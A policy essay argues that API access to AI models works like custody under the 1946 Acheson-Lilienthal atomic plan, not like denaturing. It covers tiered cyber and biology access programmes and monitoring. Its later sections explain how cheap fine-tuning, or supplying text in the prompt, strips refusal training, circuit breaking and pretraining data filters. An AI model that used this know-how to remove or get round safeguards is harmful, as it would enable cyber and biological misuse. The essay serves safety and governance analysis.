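# API access to AI models as custody rather than denaturing: the comparison with the 1946 plan for atomic energy

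## The 1946 plan and the ways AI models are released

An application programming interface, or API, lets one computer program send requests to another. Many companies that build large AI models sell access to them through APIs and keep the models on servers they control. Customers send text and get text back, but never receive a copy of the model. Other developers publish their models for anyone to download. The choice matters because people can use a capable model to cause harm, and a company with the only copy can turn a customer away or shut the service down. Once a model has been published, its developer can't stop people from using the copies they have already downloaded.

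In 1946, American planners faced a similar problem with atomic energy. They wanted other countries to have its benefits without the means to build bombs, and they had two ways to do this. One was denaturing, which meant altering uranium or plutonium so that it would still run a reactor but could not readily be used in a weapon, whoever held it. The other was custody, under which an international body would own the dangerous materials and plants and let others benefit on set terms. The claim examined here is that API access is a form of custody, because it stays safe only while the provider controls the model. Few writers on AI describe API access in the 1946 terms, so most of the parallels are inferred from the facts of the two cases.

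### The line between dangerous and safe

The plan came out of a committee that James Byrnes, the American Secretary of State, set up in January 1946 under Dean Acheson, his under secretary. The committee appointed five consultants: David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that ran dams and power stations; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos; and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company. They worked on the plan for a little over seven weeks and offered it as "a place to begin" in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The State Department published the report at the end of March as a basis for discussion and stated that it was not policy.

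The plan's central proposal was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. According to the consultants' summary in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the Authority would conduct every intrinsically dangerous operation itself, and nations and their citizens could carry on the rest under licence. The consultants rejected the more obvious arrangement, in which each country runs its own atomic industry, promises not to make bombs and admits inspectors. They did so partly because they thought national rivalry would wreck it, and partly because most of the steps toward a power reactor are also steps toward a bomb, so an inspector at a lawful plant would have to judge what its operators meant to do with the product. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a Congressional Research Service study of the negotiations, explained that the Authority would remove this difficulty because, if only the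 Authority may mine uranium, a national uranium mine is a violation whatever its purpose.

This works only if someone can say which operations are dangerous. The consultants counted an activity as dangerous if it helped to solve any one of three problems: getting the raw materials, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in the right quantity and quality, and making these into a weapon. (Uranium-235 is the form of uranium whose atoms split readily enough for a bomb; plutonium is a metal that reactors make from ordinary uranium.) Mining was therefore dangerous, even though a miner would still need factories and ordnance works to make a weapon. So was a reactor that could make bomb material after fairly minor changes to its operation. The plan also gave the Authority research on atomic explosives.

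The Acheson-Lilienthal Report defines safe activities as those that are "physically incapable" of contributing to weapons, with minimal supervision and whatever the operators choose to do. In practice, the report's consultants judged an installation by how much material it held and whether that material was denatured. An installation with small amounts of denatured material passed, provided it did not itself make large quantities of usable material. One with small amounts of undenatured material, or large amounts of denatured material, might pass with some supervision. One with large amounts of undenatured material failed. The consultants expected the line between safe and unsafe activities to move, and they wanted the Authority to do its own research, including research on explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any discovery that moved it.

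They also conceded that no atomic energy programme could consist of safe activities alone, because the fuel for a safe reactor had to come out of a dangerous plant. Even the activities that were safe regardless of anyone's intentions therefore depended on plants that were safe only because the Authority ran them. They expected dangerous reactors to supply about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from safe ones, so roughly half of a large atomic power industry would stay an international monopoly.

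### What other countries would receive

The Authority's production plants would give off a great deal of heat while making plutonium, and the simplest way to share atomic energy was to sell that heat. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report suggested that the Authority could deliver electricity to the host nation at the plant's bus bar, the conductor that collects a power station's output for transmission, or could deliver steam and leave the generating to others. The nation would then decide how to transmit, distribute and use the power. The report acknowledged that pricing would be difficult and said the Authority's charter should set principles for it. A country that bought power this way would get energy without handling the fuel.

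Research was harder to supply this way, since a laboratory that wants to experiment with a reactor needs the reactor, so the consultants proposed leasing the fuel. The Authority would still own the uranium and thorium it mined and the fissionable material it produced. A country that wanted a research reactor would submit the design for approval and advice, get a licence to build it, and lease denatured plutonium or uranium-235. The Authority would presumably deal with governments and not with private groups within their countries. The same terms would cover reactors for making radioactive materials and, later, power reactors, though the consultants thought it would take several years to accumulate enough fuel for those. Countries might then bid against one another for the power plants, with those short of coal, oil or water power bidding highest.

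The terms of the lease gave the Authority's staff access to the site, and the consultants imagined visitors who would be both colleagues and inspectors. The lease also let the Authority influence design. In its chapter on the Authority's functions, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report asks that a leased power reactor have no place where an operator could insert fresh uranium or thorium to breed new bomb material, and it suggests making the iron or lead in the reactor's structure impossible to remove. Such a reactor would also burn up its fuel and need more from the Authority's plants. The consultants mention this as an engineering fact, but it would have given the Authority regular opportunities to refuse to supply it.

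Radioactive tracers needed none of these safeguards. A tracer is a small amount of radioactive material that lets a doctor or chemist follow a substance through a body or an industrial process. The consultants called tracers perhaps the clearest safe case and saw no safety reason to limit work with them. Nations could make them in their own small reactors, or buy material from the Authority's plants and purify it.

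The lease is the most relevant of these arrangements to the later argument, because it shows that the consultants meant denaturing and custody to be used together. Leased material was always to be denatured and to remain the Authority's property. Ownership allowed the Authority to set conditions and send inspectors to check that they were met, but it could not stop a government from seizing the material by force. The denaturant would still delay a government that had broken the lease. To make bombs from the fuel in a leased power reactor, a country would have to shut the reactor down, remove the radioactive waste products from the fuel, separate out the denaturant and build weapon plants. The consultants guessed that this might take two or three years and yield a small number of weapons.

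They applied the same reasoning to the Authority's own property. They did not think a guard force could hold a plant against the country it stood in, so they wanted stocks denatured or kept at low concentration as far as practicable. They estimated that after a seizure, the country would need a year or more to make enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. In the worst case, the plan therefore offered time and an unmistakable warning.

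### How denaturing works, and how well

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ in weight because they have different numbers of neutrons. They behave almost identically in chemical reactions, which depend on an atom's electrons, but their nuclear behaviour can differ greatly. Denaturing a bomb material means mixing in another isotope of the same element that makes it unsuitable for explosives but leaves it usable in a reactor. Dissolving the metal and precipitating the unwanted part, which can remove an ordinary impurity, does not separate the isotopes. That takes a plant that sorts atoms by small differences in mass, like the enormous wartime works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

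Secrecy kept most of this out of the March document, and readers made their own assumptions about what was missing. *Time* magazine called the passage on denaturing the heart and soul of the whole scheme and described the plan as one for distributing harmless materials freely, without mentioning the lease. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, then brought together a group of its leading scientists to assess how much safety denaturing could provide. Twelve of them signed a statement, including Hans Bethe, Glenn Seaborg and two of the original consultants, Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas. The State Department (1946) released the statement on 9 April in a follow-up to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

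The scientists estimated that a country starting from nothing would probably need between one and three years to build separation plants, similar to those at Oak Ridge but smaller, and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If a country already had such plants ready, bomb production would become significant after only some months. They concluded that without reasonable assurance that no such plants exist, it would be unwise to count on denaturing for even a year. The value of the denaturant therefore depended on whether anyone had the equipment to remove it, and a control system would have to keep checking for that equipment.

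The scientists were also more cautious than the March document about the chemistry and physics. The consultants had written there that denaturing would make material unusable for effective explosives by any method then known, unless someone removed the denaturant, and would do so without any essential loss to peaceful users. According to the State Department release, denaturing would in some cases only reduce a weapon's effectiveness by a large factor, and its effect on peaceful uses varied from one material to another. The scientists still expected denaturing to help within the larger plan, but they denied that a system of control based solely on it could provide adequate safety, and they pointed out that the March document had never claimed it could.

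Denaturing has since worked much better for uranium than for plutonium. Most power reactors now run on low-enriched uranium, in which uranium-235 makes up a few per cent and the heavier uranium-238 nearly all the rest. Nobody can make a bomb from such fuel without enriching it further, so, as in the 1946 plan, the protection is good against anyone who lacks an enrichment plant. For plutonium the natural denaturant is plutonium-240, which builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a device made with "reactor-grade" plutonium, with a yield below 20 kilotons, and it declassified the fact in 1977, as the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* records. Jones (2013) cautions that the government has never released the exact plutonium-240 content and that in 1962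 the label covered anything above 7 per cent. But the case against denatured plutonium does not depend on this one test, and Jones holds that the United States had no need to test every mixture to know that such material works. The Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) gives the official view that virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes can make a nuclear weapon, although some are less convenient or efficient. Uranium-238 also turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons, so a reactor running on well-denatured uranium produces the metal that denaturing protects poorly. In 1972 Wu judged denaturing a forecast that was still undemonstrated in practice after 25 years, which seems harsh on uranium but about right for plutonium.

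### Baruch's version

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and long-serving presidential adviser, to present the American proposal to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. In his speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority and the lease, and told the delegates that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. He still wanted the Authority to supply denatured material, with safeguards on its use.

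The consultants had wanted the Authority to own and work the mines, but Baruch asked for "dominion" over raw materials and left the form of control to depend on geology and economics. Wu traced the change to Baruch's advisers and to mining interests, who thought international ownership unmanageable and an affront to private enterprise. Baruch's largest addition was punishment for violations, including seizing the Authority's plants and separating bomb material without permission. He insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the penalty. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out, and the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* treats its addition as Baruch's one major change. The proposed limit on the veto became one of the Soviet Union's main reasons for refusing the plan, which was dead by early 1947.

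The Authority never came into being, so nobody leased fuel on the 1946 terms. The plan offers a careful design to compare with AI, but no operating record to show whether lessees would have kept to the lease.

### Weights, downloads and servers

An AI model that writes text consists mainly of its weights, often many billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is useful. Training a leading model takes a vast amount of computing, but the finished weights are files that are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model or train it further on data they choose, and further training may change what it will and won't produce.

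An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The developer may attach a licence that forbids certain uses, and can perhaps sue someone who breaks it, but cannot switch off the model on another person's machine. If the developer publishes an improved version, users can keep the old one.

With API access, the weights stay with the provider, the company or body that runs the model for others, and users send it requests. For example, a tenant might use a phone app to make a letter to her landlord shorter and more polite. The app company's software adds a few instructions to the letter and sends both to the provider. The provider's servers check which account the request comes from, the model rewrites the letter in a data centre that may be on another continent, and the new version comes back by the same route within a few seconds. The provider charges the app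 company a small amount and may keep a record of the exchange. Neither the tenant nor the app company has acquired any part of the model, and if the provider closes the app's account, the rewriting feature stops working until the app company finds another supplier.

If she had asked for help with a poison instead, the request would have been subject to the provider's safeguards, the measures meant to stop harmful use. One is refusal training, which is further training that makes a model likely to decline certain requests. Its effects are in the weights, so they go wherever the weights go. Filters and monitoring run on the provider's servers, outside the model. Filters are separate programs that scan requests and answers and can block either. Monitoring is used to look for patterns across many requests that no single one would reveal, such as an account asking for a dangerous procedure in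 twenty innocent-looking pieces, and it can lead the provider to suspend the account. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the effects of refusal training, at least to begin with, and gets filters only if they choose to install them.

Providers can offer tiered access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the general public is refused. A security firm that tests its clients' networks by attacking them might prove its identity, explain its work and sign an agreement. The provider's filters would then let through questions about software flaws that they would block from an anonymous account. Both accounts may use the same weights and differ only in a rule on the server. The provider can rewrite that rule or move the firm back to the ordinary tier.

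An API gives a provider custody of a model, however, only if the provider and its trusted partners hold the only copies. Companies can also download an open-weight model, run it on their own servers and sell access through an API, which looks to the customer just like the service in the example. But if one such company refuses a customer, the customer can go to a competitor with the same weights or run the model at home, so the company's rules do not bind a determined user.

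## The case that API access is custody

When the provider and its partners hold the only copies of a model, the argument that API access is custody runs as follows:

1. A safeguard amounts to custody if it stops working once the holder loses control of the dangerous thing. It amounts to denaturing if it still hinders whoever takes the thing.
2. An API service depends on account checks, filters and monitoring, which run on the provider's servers, and on refusal training, which is in the weights.
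3. Someone who copies the weights leaves the checks, filters and monitoring behind, and can remove the refusal training with a little further training.
4. The safeguards therefore last only as long as the provider controls the weights, so API access is a form of custody.

The first premise is an inference from the 1946 plan, whose designers never stated it as a test. But they counted an activity as safe only if it was safe whatever its operators chose to do, and they judged denaturing by how long it would delay a government that had seized the material.

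### What happens when the holder loses control

Suppose a government seizes a store of denatured uranium. Before it can make a bomb, it must put the uranium through a separation plant, which by the 1946 estimates could take from some months to three years. Now suppose someone copies the weights of a commercial model. The thief needs powerful computers to run them, but data centres all over the world already have such computers for ordinary business. By contrast, a separation plant outside the Authority's hands would itself have been a violation. The copied weights don't include the provider's filters, and nobody monitors the thief's requests.

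The refusal training comes with the file, but it is a weak denaturant. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain that further training, or fine-tuning, can bypass a published model's built-in safeguards at very little cost. They also cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for another purpose. They are writing about published weights, but a stolen copy would be just as easy to retrain.

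Encryption also depends on custody. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of its most capable models, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A thief who takes an encrypted file without the key can't use it, so this protection goes with the file. But the provider needs the key whenever it runs the model, so the protection lasts only while the provider controls the key.

The difference from uranium is one of degree, because denaturing also gives little protection against a country that has a separation plant ready. It is still large, because the denaturant would have caused a delay of months at worst and years at best, and nothing in an API service is designed to cause such a delay after a theft.

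### Shevlane's structured access

The argument builds on an idea from Toby Shevlane of the University of Oxford, who did not use the 1946 vocabulary. Shevlane (2022) wrote *Structured Access* in response to a debate about which parts of their work AI researchers should publish. He pointed out that a model is both a file that people can inspect and copy and a tool that people can use, and that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. He compared this to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building. OpenAI had already done something similar in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model that it offered only through its own servers, but Shevlane named the practice and developed a theory of it.

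In his account, the developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. The restrictions can be part of the software or of the procedure for getting access. A developer who doesn't want a model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from its training data, or turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. Neither measure is very effective if the customer has the weights and can train the model on what it lacks. The need to prevent modification and reproduction makes structured access a form of custody.

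Shevlane thought that developers could not get the same result by publishing some parts of a system and withholding others, because any information that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its makers worried that it would say offensive things. Users couldn't run the chatbot without replacing that code, but those who found a substitute online had the complete system. A developer also can't take information back after publishing it, or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

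Shevlane preferred cloud services to software on the customer's own computer for much the same reason. A developer can build some controls into installed software, such as a licence key that expires, but can't see how the customer uses the software, and he called the effort "an uphill struggle". On its own servers the developer can vet customers, limit how many questions they ask, watch for misuse and change the rules later. He accepted that some systems, such as self-driving cars, have to run locally because they can't depend on a good internet connection.

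Shevlane took seriously the charge that API access centralises power in the hands of developers, who have a commercial interest in deciding who gets access. His main reply was that governments can regulate those decisions, just as they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, his shorter account of the same work, also suggested handing the decisions to a neutral third party. He also doubted that publishing a model would spread power, noting that making handcuffs widely available does not spread the power of arrest. Publishing a model lets each person use it but gives them no say in how anyone else does, and the people who gain most may already be powerful.

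The point about freedom and power seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection to structured access. A person with an open-weight model has no say over other users, but is also free of the developer's control. Shevlane's better answer is regulation by an outside body, but an API only makes that possible, and someone still has to set up the regulator.

For GPT-3, OpenAI sorted applications by type. It allowed programs that extracted keywords, banned spam, and judged social media tools case by case. It also discouraged developers from building a chatbot that would talk about anything. Companies now sell such chatbots to the public. They keep their strictest vetting for a few fields in which the models have become dangerous, chiefly cybersecurity and biology, and they mostly vet the customer rather than the application.

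### One model sold as two

The clearest case is a pair of models that the American company Anthropic launched in June 2026. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and run infrastructure. Anthropic described them in its announcement as the same underlying model with different safeguards, and charged the same price for both.

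Suppose a freelance programmer with a Fable 5 account finds a flaw in some software and asks for code that exploits it. Before Fable 5 can answer, one of the filters, an AI system called a classifier, detects that the request concerns cybersecurity. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, then handles the request, and the service tells the programmer about the switch. An engineer at an electricity company with access to Mythos 5 sends the same request, and the model that the programmer could not reach writes the code. If the engineer then asks how to alter a virus, the biology classifier will presumably intercept the request, because Anthropic lifted only the cyber safeguards for this group. Anthropic also planned a tier for biologists that lifts the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeps the cyber safeguards.

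For most work the two services are hard to tell apart. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to the weaker model, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed in effect as well as Mythos 5. The exception was offensive cyber tasks, on which Fable 5 made no progress with the classifiers on, though nobody in those tests was trying to evade them. The next generations followed the same pattern. On one test of scientific research listed on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

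The pair is a good illustration of custody. The programmer, the engineer and the biologist are separated by rules about who may ask what, and Anthropic can edit those rules without changing the model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model with no classifiers, and so would have fewer restrictions than any customer Anthropic has approved.

### Who gets the restricted models

Anthropic supplies Mythos models to defenders mainly through Project Glasswing, which it began on 7 April 2026 with an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company thought the model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely, and wanted technology and security firms to use it to strengthen their defences. The project started with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, and added 150 more in June from sectors such as power, water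 and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Organisations outside Glasswing can get access in other ways. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began by giving vetted security teams reduced safeguards on its less powerful models, with Mythos models to follow, as SecurityWeek reported. It now covers Mythos 5.2. A similar programme exists for life scientists. Business customers can also have Mythos 5 scan their own code for weaknesses and suggest repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. This service is narrower because these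 customers get only the results of one task.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers above the ordinary service. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue, which makes some general models less likely to refuse defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red is for approved businesses that do advanced security testing, and it includes models OpenAI trained specially for this work. According to OpenAI's help page, customers may not resell their access, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Applicants go through identity checks and sign legal statements about their work, and individual account holders must also use a physical security key.

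*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models completed requests for help with advanced attacks, such as getting past a login system, under different access tiers. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main general model, completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with the normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters on the servers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version of Sol available only under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

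These figures complicate the argument for custody. Removing the filters made almost no difference in this test, so the refusals must have come from Sol's own training, and a thief who stole Sol would at first have a model that refused nearly every such request. But the figures also show how many of these refusals further training can remove. OpenAI did that training with its own staff and data and did not publish the cost, so the figures don't establish that a thief could do it as well or as cheaply. A thief might not need to, because the weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber are also files that could be stolen, and that model would comply without further training.

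OpenAI imposed tighter limits on GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI at first reserved the model's advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model with its ordinary safeguards went to organisations in Daybreak and then to paying ChatGPT customers and developers. According to OpenAI's help page, Blue users now get fewer refusals on Astra only if their organisation also has approval for Red. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, requires Red outright, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a further, separate approval. OpenAI can also reduce a customer's access, because it trained Astra to refuse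 more kinds of requests from users it has flagged as high risk.

The charge of centralisation has returned in a more concrete form. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. In June 2026, after an export-control order had interrupted access to Mythos 5, the American government chose which organisations could have it back. The Indian Express quoted a lawyer from a free-speech group who complained that nobody knew how the government had picked them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also objected to the government choosing the customers. A public body was now making the decision instead of a company, as Shevlane recommended, but without the published standards that would have made it accountable.

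### Electricity, leased fuel and tracers

The 1946 plan offered other countries electricity, leased fuel and radioactive tracers, and each has a rough counterpart in AI. The pairings in the table are inferences from how the arrangements work.

| 1946 arrangement | AI counterpart | What the user holds | What restrains a user who breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity or steam from the Authority's plants | API access | Electricity; the model's answers | The supplier can stop supplying |
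| Denatured fuel on lease | Weights running on the premises of a customer or partner state | The fuel; a copy of the weights | The denaturant and inspections; any locks that the provider has built in |
| Radioactive tracers | Small open-weight models | The tracer; the whole model | Nothing; a tracer is no use for a bomb, and the model is supposed to be too weak to do much harm |

An API customer is in the position of a country that bought electricity at the bus bar, rather than one that leased a reactor. Like the lessee, the customer uses something that belongs to someone else, but a country with a leased reactor had the fuel on its own soil and could decide to keep it. A country that bought electricity never had any fuel, and if it broke the agreement it would have only the electricity it had already used. The API customer has never had the model, so the provider can close the account without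 having to recover anything.

The lease is more like what Shevlane called local deployment, in which the model runs on the customer's hardware. Some of the technical protections he surveyed resemble the consultants' ideas for leased reactors. The consultants wanted a reactor with nowhere to insert fresh uranium. Computer scientists have proposed models that stop working properly if anyone alters their weights, and models that need a secret key to perform well. These would be attempts at a real denaturant, but Shevlane was doubtful about how well any of them would hold up against a determined customer. Without them, the provider has only the contract. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. The 1946 lease provided for inspectors, but Meta had none. A cloud company that runs a model on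 its own servers for the provider also resembles a leaseholder, although its customers are still like people buying electricity from a reactor.

Tracers are the loosest match, because a tracer is generally the wrong kind of material for a bomb, however much of it someone collects, while a small model differs from a large one only in how much it can do. OpenAI relied on that difference in 2019, when it published the smaller versions of its GPT-2 language model first because it believed they would write less convincing fake news. Shevlane thought size was a very imprecise control, because the smaller models were worse at everything, including harmless uses. Size is also a poor guide to danger over time, since better training methods may give small models abilities that only large ones had before.

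Even the comparison with electricity is imperfect in one respect. Electricity can't destroy a city, but it can help run a separation plant, so *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggests that the Authority use its contacts with power producers to stay informed about demand. The output of an AI model, however, may be harmful in itself. A working exploit is a kind of weapon, and the customer can keep it after the provider closes the account. Enough ordinary answers may also help someone train a rival model by distillation, which means using one model's outputs to teach another.

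The Authority could therefore have sold electricity safely as long as it kept the reactors. An AI provider has to keep the weights and also control what customers can ask the model to do. These are the two parts of Shevlane's structured access. With an unfiltered API, the provider would still have custody of the weights, but the model would write exploits for any paying customer.

### What the provider can do, and what it cannot count

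Custody gives the provider the means to exercise that control. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default, including traffic that arrives through other companies' platforms, to find attacks spread over many requests. OpenAI monitors Astra whenever the model uses software tools, and can halt a task that appears to exceed what the user authorised. AI providers can see the content of requests, whereas the Authority's meters would have shown only how much electricity a country used, not what the electricity was for. This access is a considerable intrusion on customers. Anthropic has announced an alternative in which automated checks run on records that stay in the customer's own systems.

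A provider can also correct its mistakes. Anthropic set Fable 5's filters wider than it wanted, blocking most questions about biology and chemistry, because it preferred to release the model early and narrow them afterwards. That is reasonable only if the developer can change the rules after release. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has to be right about dangers that nobody has yet seen. Shevlane connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that people discover the effects of a technology only when it is too late to reverse them. Custody also lets a provider withdraw a model. OpenAI plans to remove an older security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from its API in February 2027, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user after the June export-control order.

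The comparison with uranium is weakest on how a custodian knows that it still has custody. The Authority could have detected missing uranium by comparing the weight of what went into a plant with the weight of what came out. The consultants trusted this kind of bookkeeping enough to suggest leaving some ore deposits alone if they would be hard to audit. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a provider that checks its model weights after a theft will find all of them. To detect the theft, it has to notice the copying itself or recognise its model in use somewhere else.

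A reactor also uses up its uranium, so a country that broke its lease would have had a limited amount of material and could not have expected more from the Authority. Losing a few kilograms would therefore have been a serious but limited failure for the Authority. A copy of a model's weights can answer questions indefinitely, and its holder can make more copies or put it online, so the loss of a single copy permanently ends the AI provider's custody of that model.

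A stolen model goes out of date as better models appear. In Anthropic's own tests of cyber skills, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 per cent without its safeguards, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent. But a thief can still use the old model to attack any system whose owners haven't repaired it. The test result also means that an ordinary model has caught up with a restricted one, so Anthropic now has to vet people who want full use of Opus as well.

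## The case that a safeguarded service is a form of denaturing

The argument for custody depends on what happens after a model is stolen. A critic could reply that hardly anyone who uses an AI model will ever steal one, and that the comparison with 1946 should start from what ordinary users receive, which is a service. Like the denatured fuel in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a public service such as Claude Fable 5 keeps its peaceful uses but cannot readily be put to dangerous ones. The freelance programmer can use it for almost any job, and the filters withhold the exploit whatever he intends, as the consultants' definition of a safe activity required.

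Denaturing, like a filter, could be defeated, and a country with separation plants ready could have done so within months. Separating uranium and getting past a filter both take time, and on this view a safeguard counts as denaturing if it delays an attacker long enough to matter. The critic can also point out that leased fuel was to be denatured and to remain the Authority's property, so showing that API access is custody does not rule out that it is also denaturing.

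AI developers justify public release in terms that fit this argument, although they speak of safeguards rather than denaturing. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so Anthropic must believe that the safeguards made Fable 5 fit for the public. Reflection AI, which publishes open-weight models, has to make its case about the model alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that its Beam model refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests and complies with 81.5 per cent of harmless ones. These figures measure how well the model resists harmful use and how much of its peaceful use it keeps. It fails on nearly a fifth of harmless requests, a much larger loss than the consultants expected from denatured uranium.

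### Where the protection is

The difficulty with this argument is that a customer doesn't hold a service the way a country would have held leased fuel. The fuel would have been in the country's own reactor, and it would have stayed denatured even if the Authority had closed. Fable 5's filters run on Anthropic's servers, and its customers hold only answers. An answer without an exploit still has none when somebody else reads it, so one could call the answer denatured. But Anthropic has to produce that result again for every request, and it can change the result by changing a rule, as it does for the organisations with Mythos 5. The critic is right about what the customer gets, but that result depends on the provider's custody of the model.

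Refusal training has a better claim to the word, because it is in the weights and travels with them. It does not last well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, reports the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper", which suppresses a model's abilities and leaves them in place underneath. That would explain why further training brings them back so quickly. According to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a few hundred steps of retraining can consistently undo the existing protections against tampering, and sometimes it takes fewer. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.)

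Removing refusals has become routine. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has a version without refusals. On Hugging Face, where developers publish models, a search for such versions returns more than 8,000 results, though many are presumably variants of the same few originals.

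Retraining can also remove a model's protection by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a form of extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject. They then retrained the protected models on ordinary encyclopaedia text, as a company might when adapting a model to its own documents, and the protection quickly failed. A denaturant that came out during normal reactor operation would similarly have been of little use to the consultants.

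### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict enormous amounts of text. Data filtering removes text on a chosen subject before this stage begins, which leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. This is the closest thing in AI to real denaturing, because anyone who downloads or steals the weights gets a model with the same gap.

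O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch to test how well filtering the training data works. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, a program flagged every document that contained at least two terms associated with dangerous biology. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, between 8 and 10 per cent of the total. In a weaker version, an AI classifier rechecked the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and the researchers put nearly half of them back.

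The researchers tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46 per cent on the standard set of questions, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder version, in which the model had to assess each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not suffer noticeably. The researchers then retrained the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after pretraining withstood.

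The result is less impressive when measured in money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable text would need less than 100 dollars of computing to undo the protection. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the retraining needed is not large, but expect that getting the text would be harder. Theirs came from a research collection that cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble.

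Getting the text accounts for most of the delay, so the text is the closest equivalent of the separation plant. But anyone can have a copy of the text once somebody has assembled it, whereas a separation plant serves only whoever controls it.

Filtering can also be defeated by supplying the missing information, most simply by including it in the question, whereas making a bomb from denatured uranium requires removing the denaturant. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the models could read the relevant abstract, the filtered ones did well too. A model that can search the web might therefore find what the filter removed. Adding circuit breaking prevented the filtered models from using the abstracts in this way, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who supplied the information and also retrained the model.

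The researchers point out that a person could find easily available information without the model, so the model would add little. This argument is reasonable for a single fact but less reassuring for a long procedure, where a capable model could help someone understand and apply what they had found.

### Stronger filters and cheaper attacks

Later studies have widened the gap. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A page about indoor farming might lose a phrase about food poisoning and keep the rest. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked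 better on larger models, which is encouraging because the commercial models that people worry about are far larger than those in the study.

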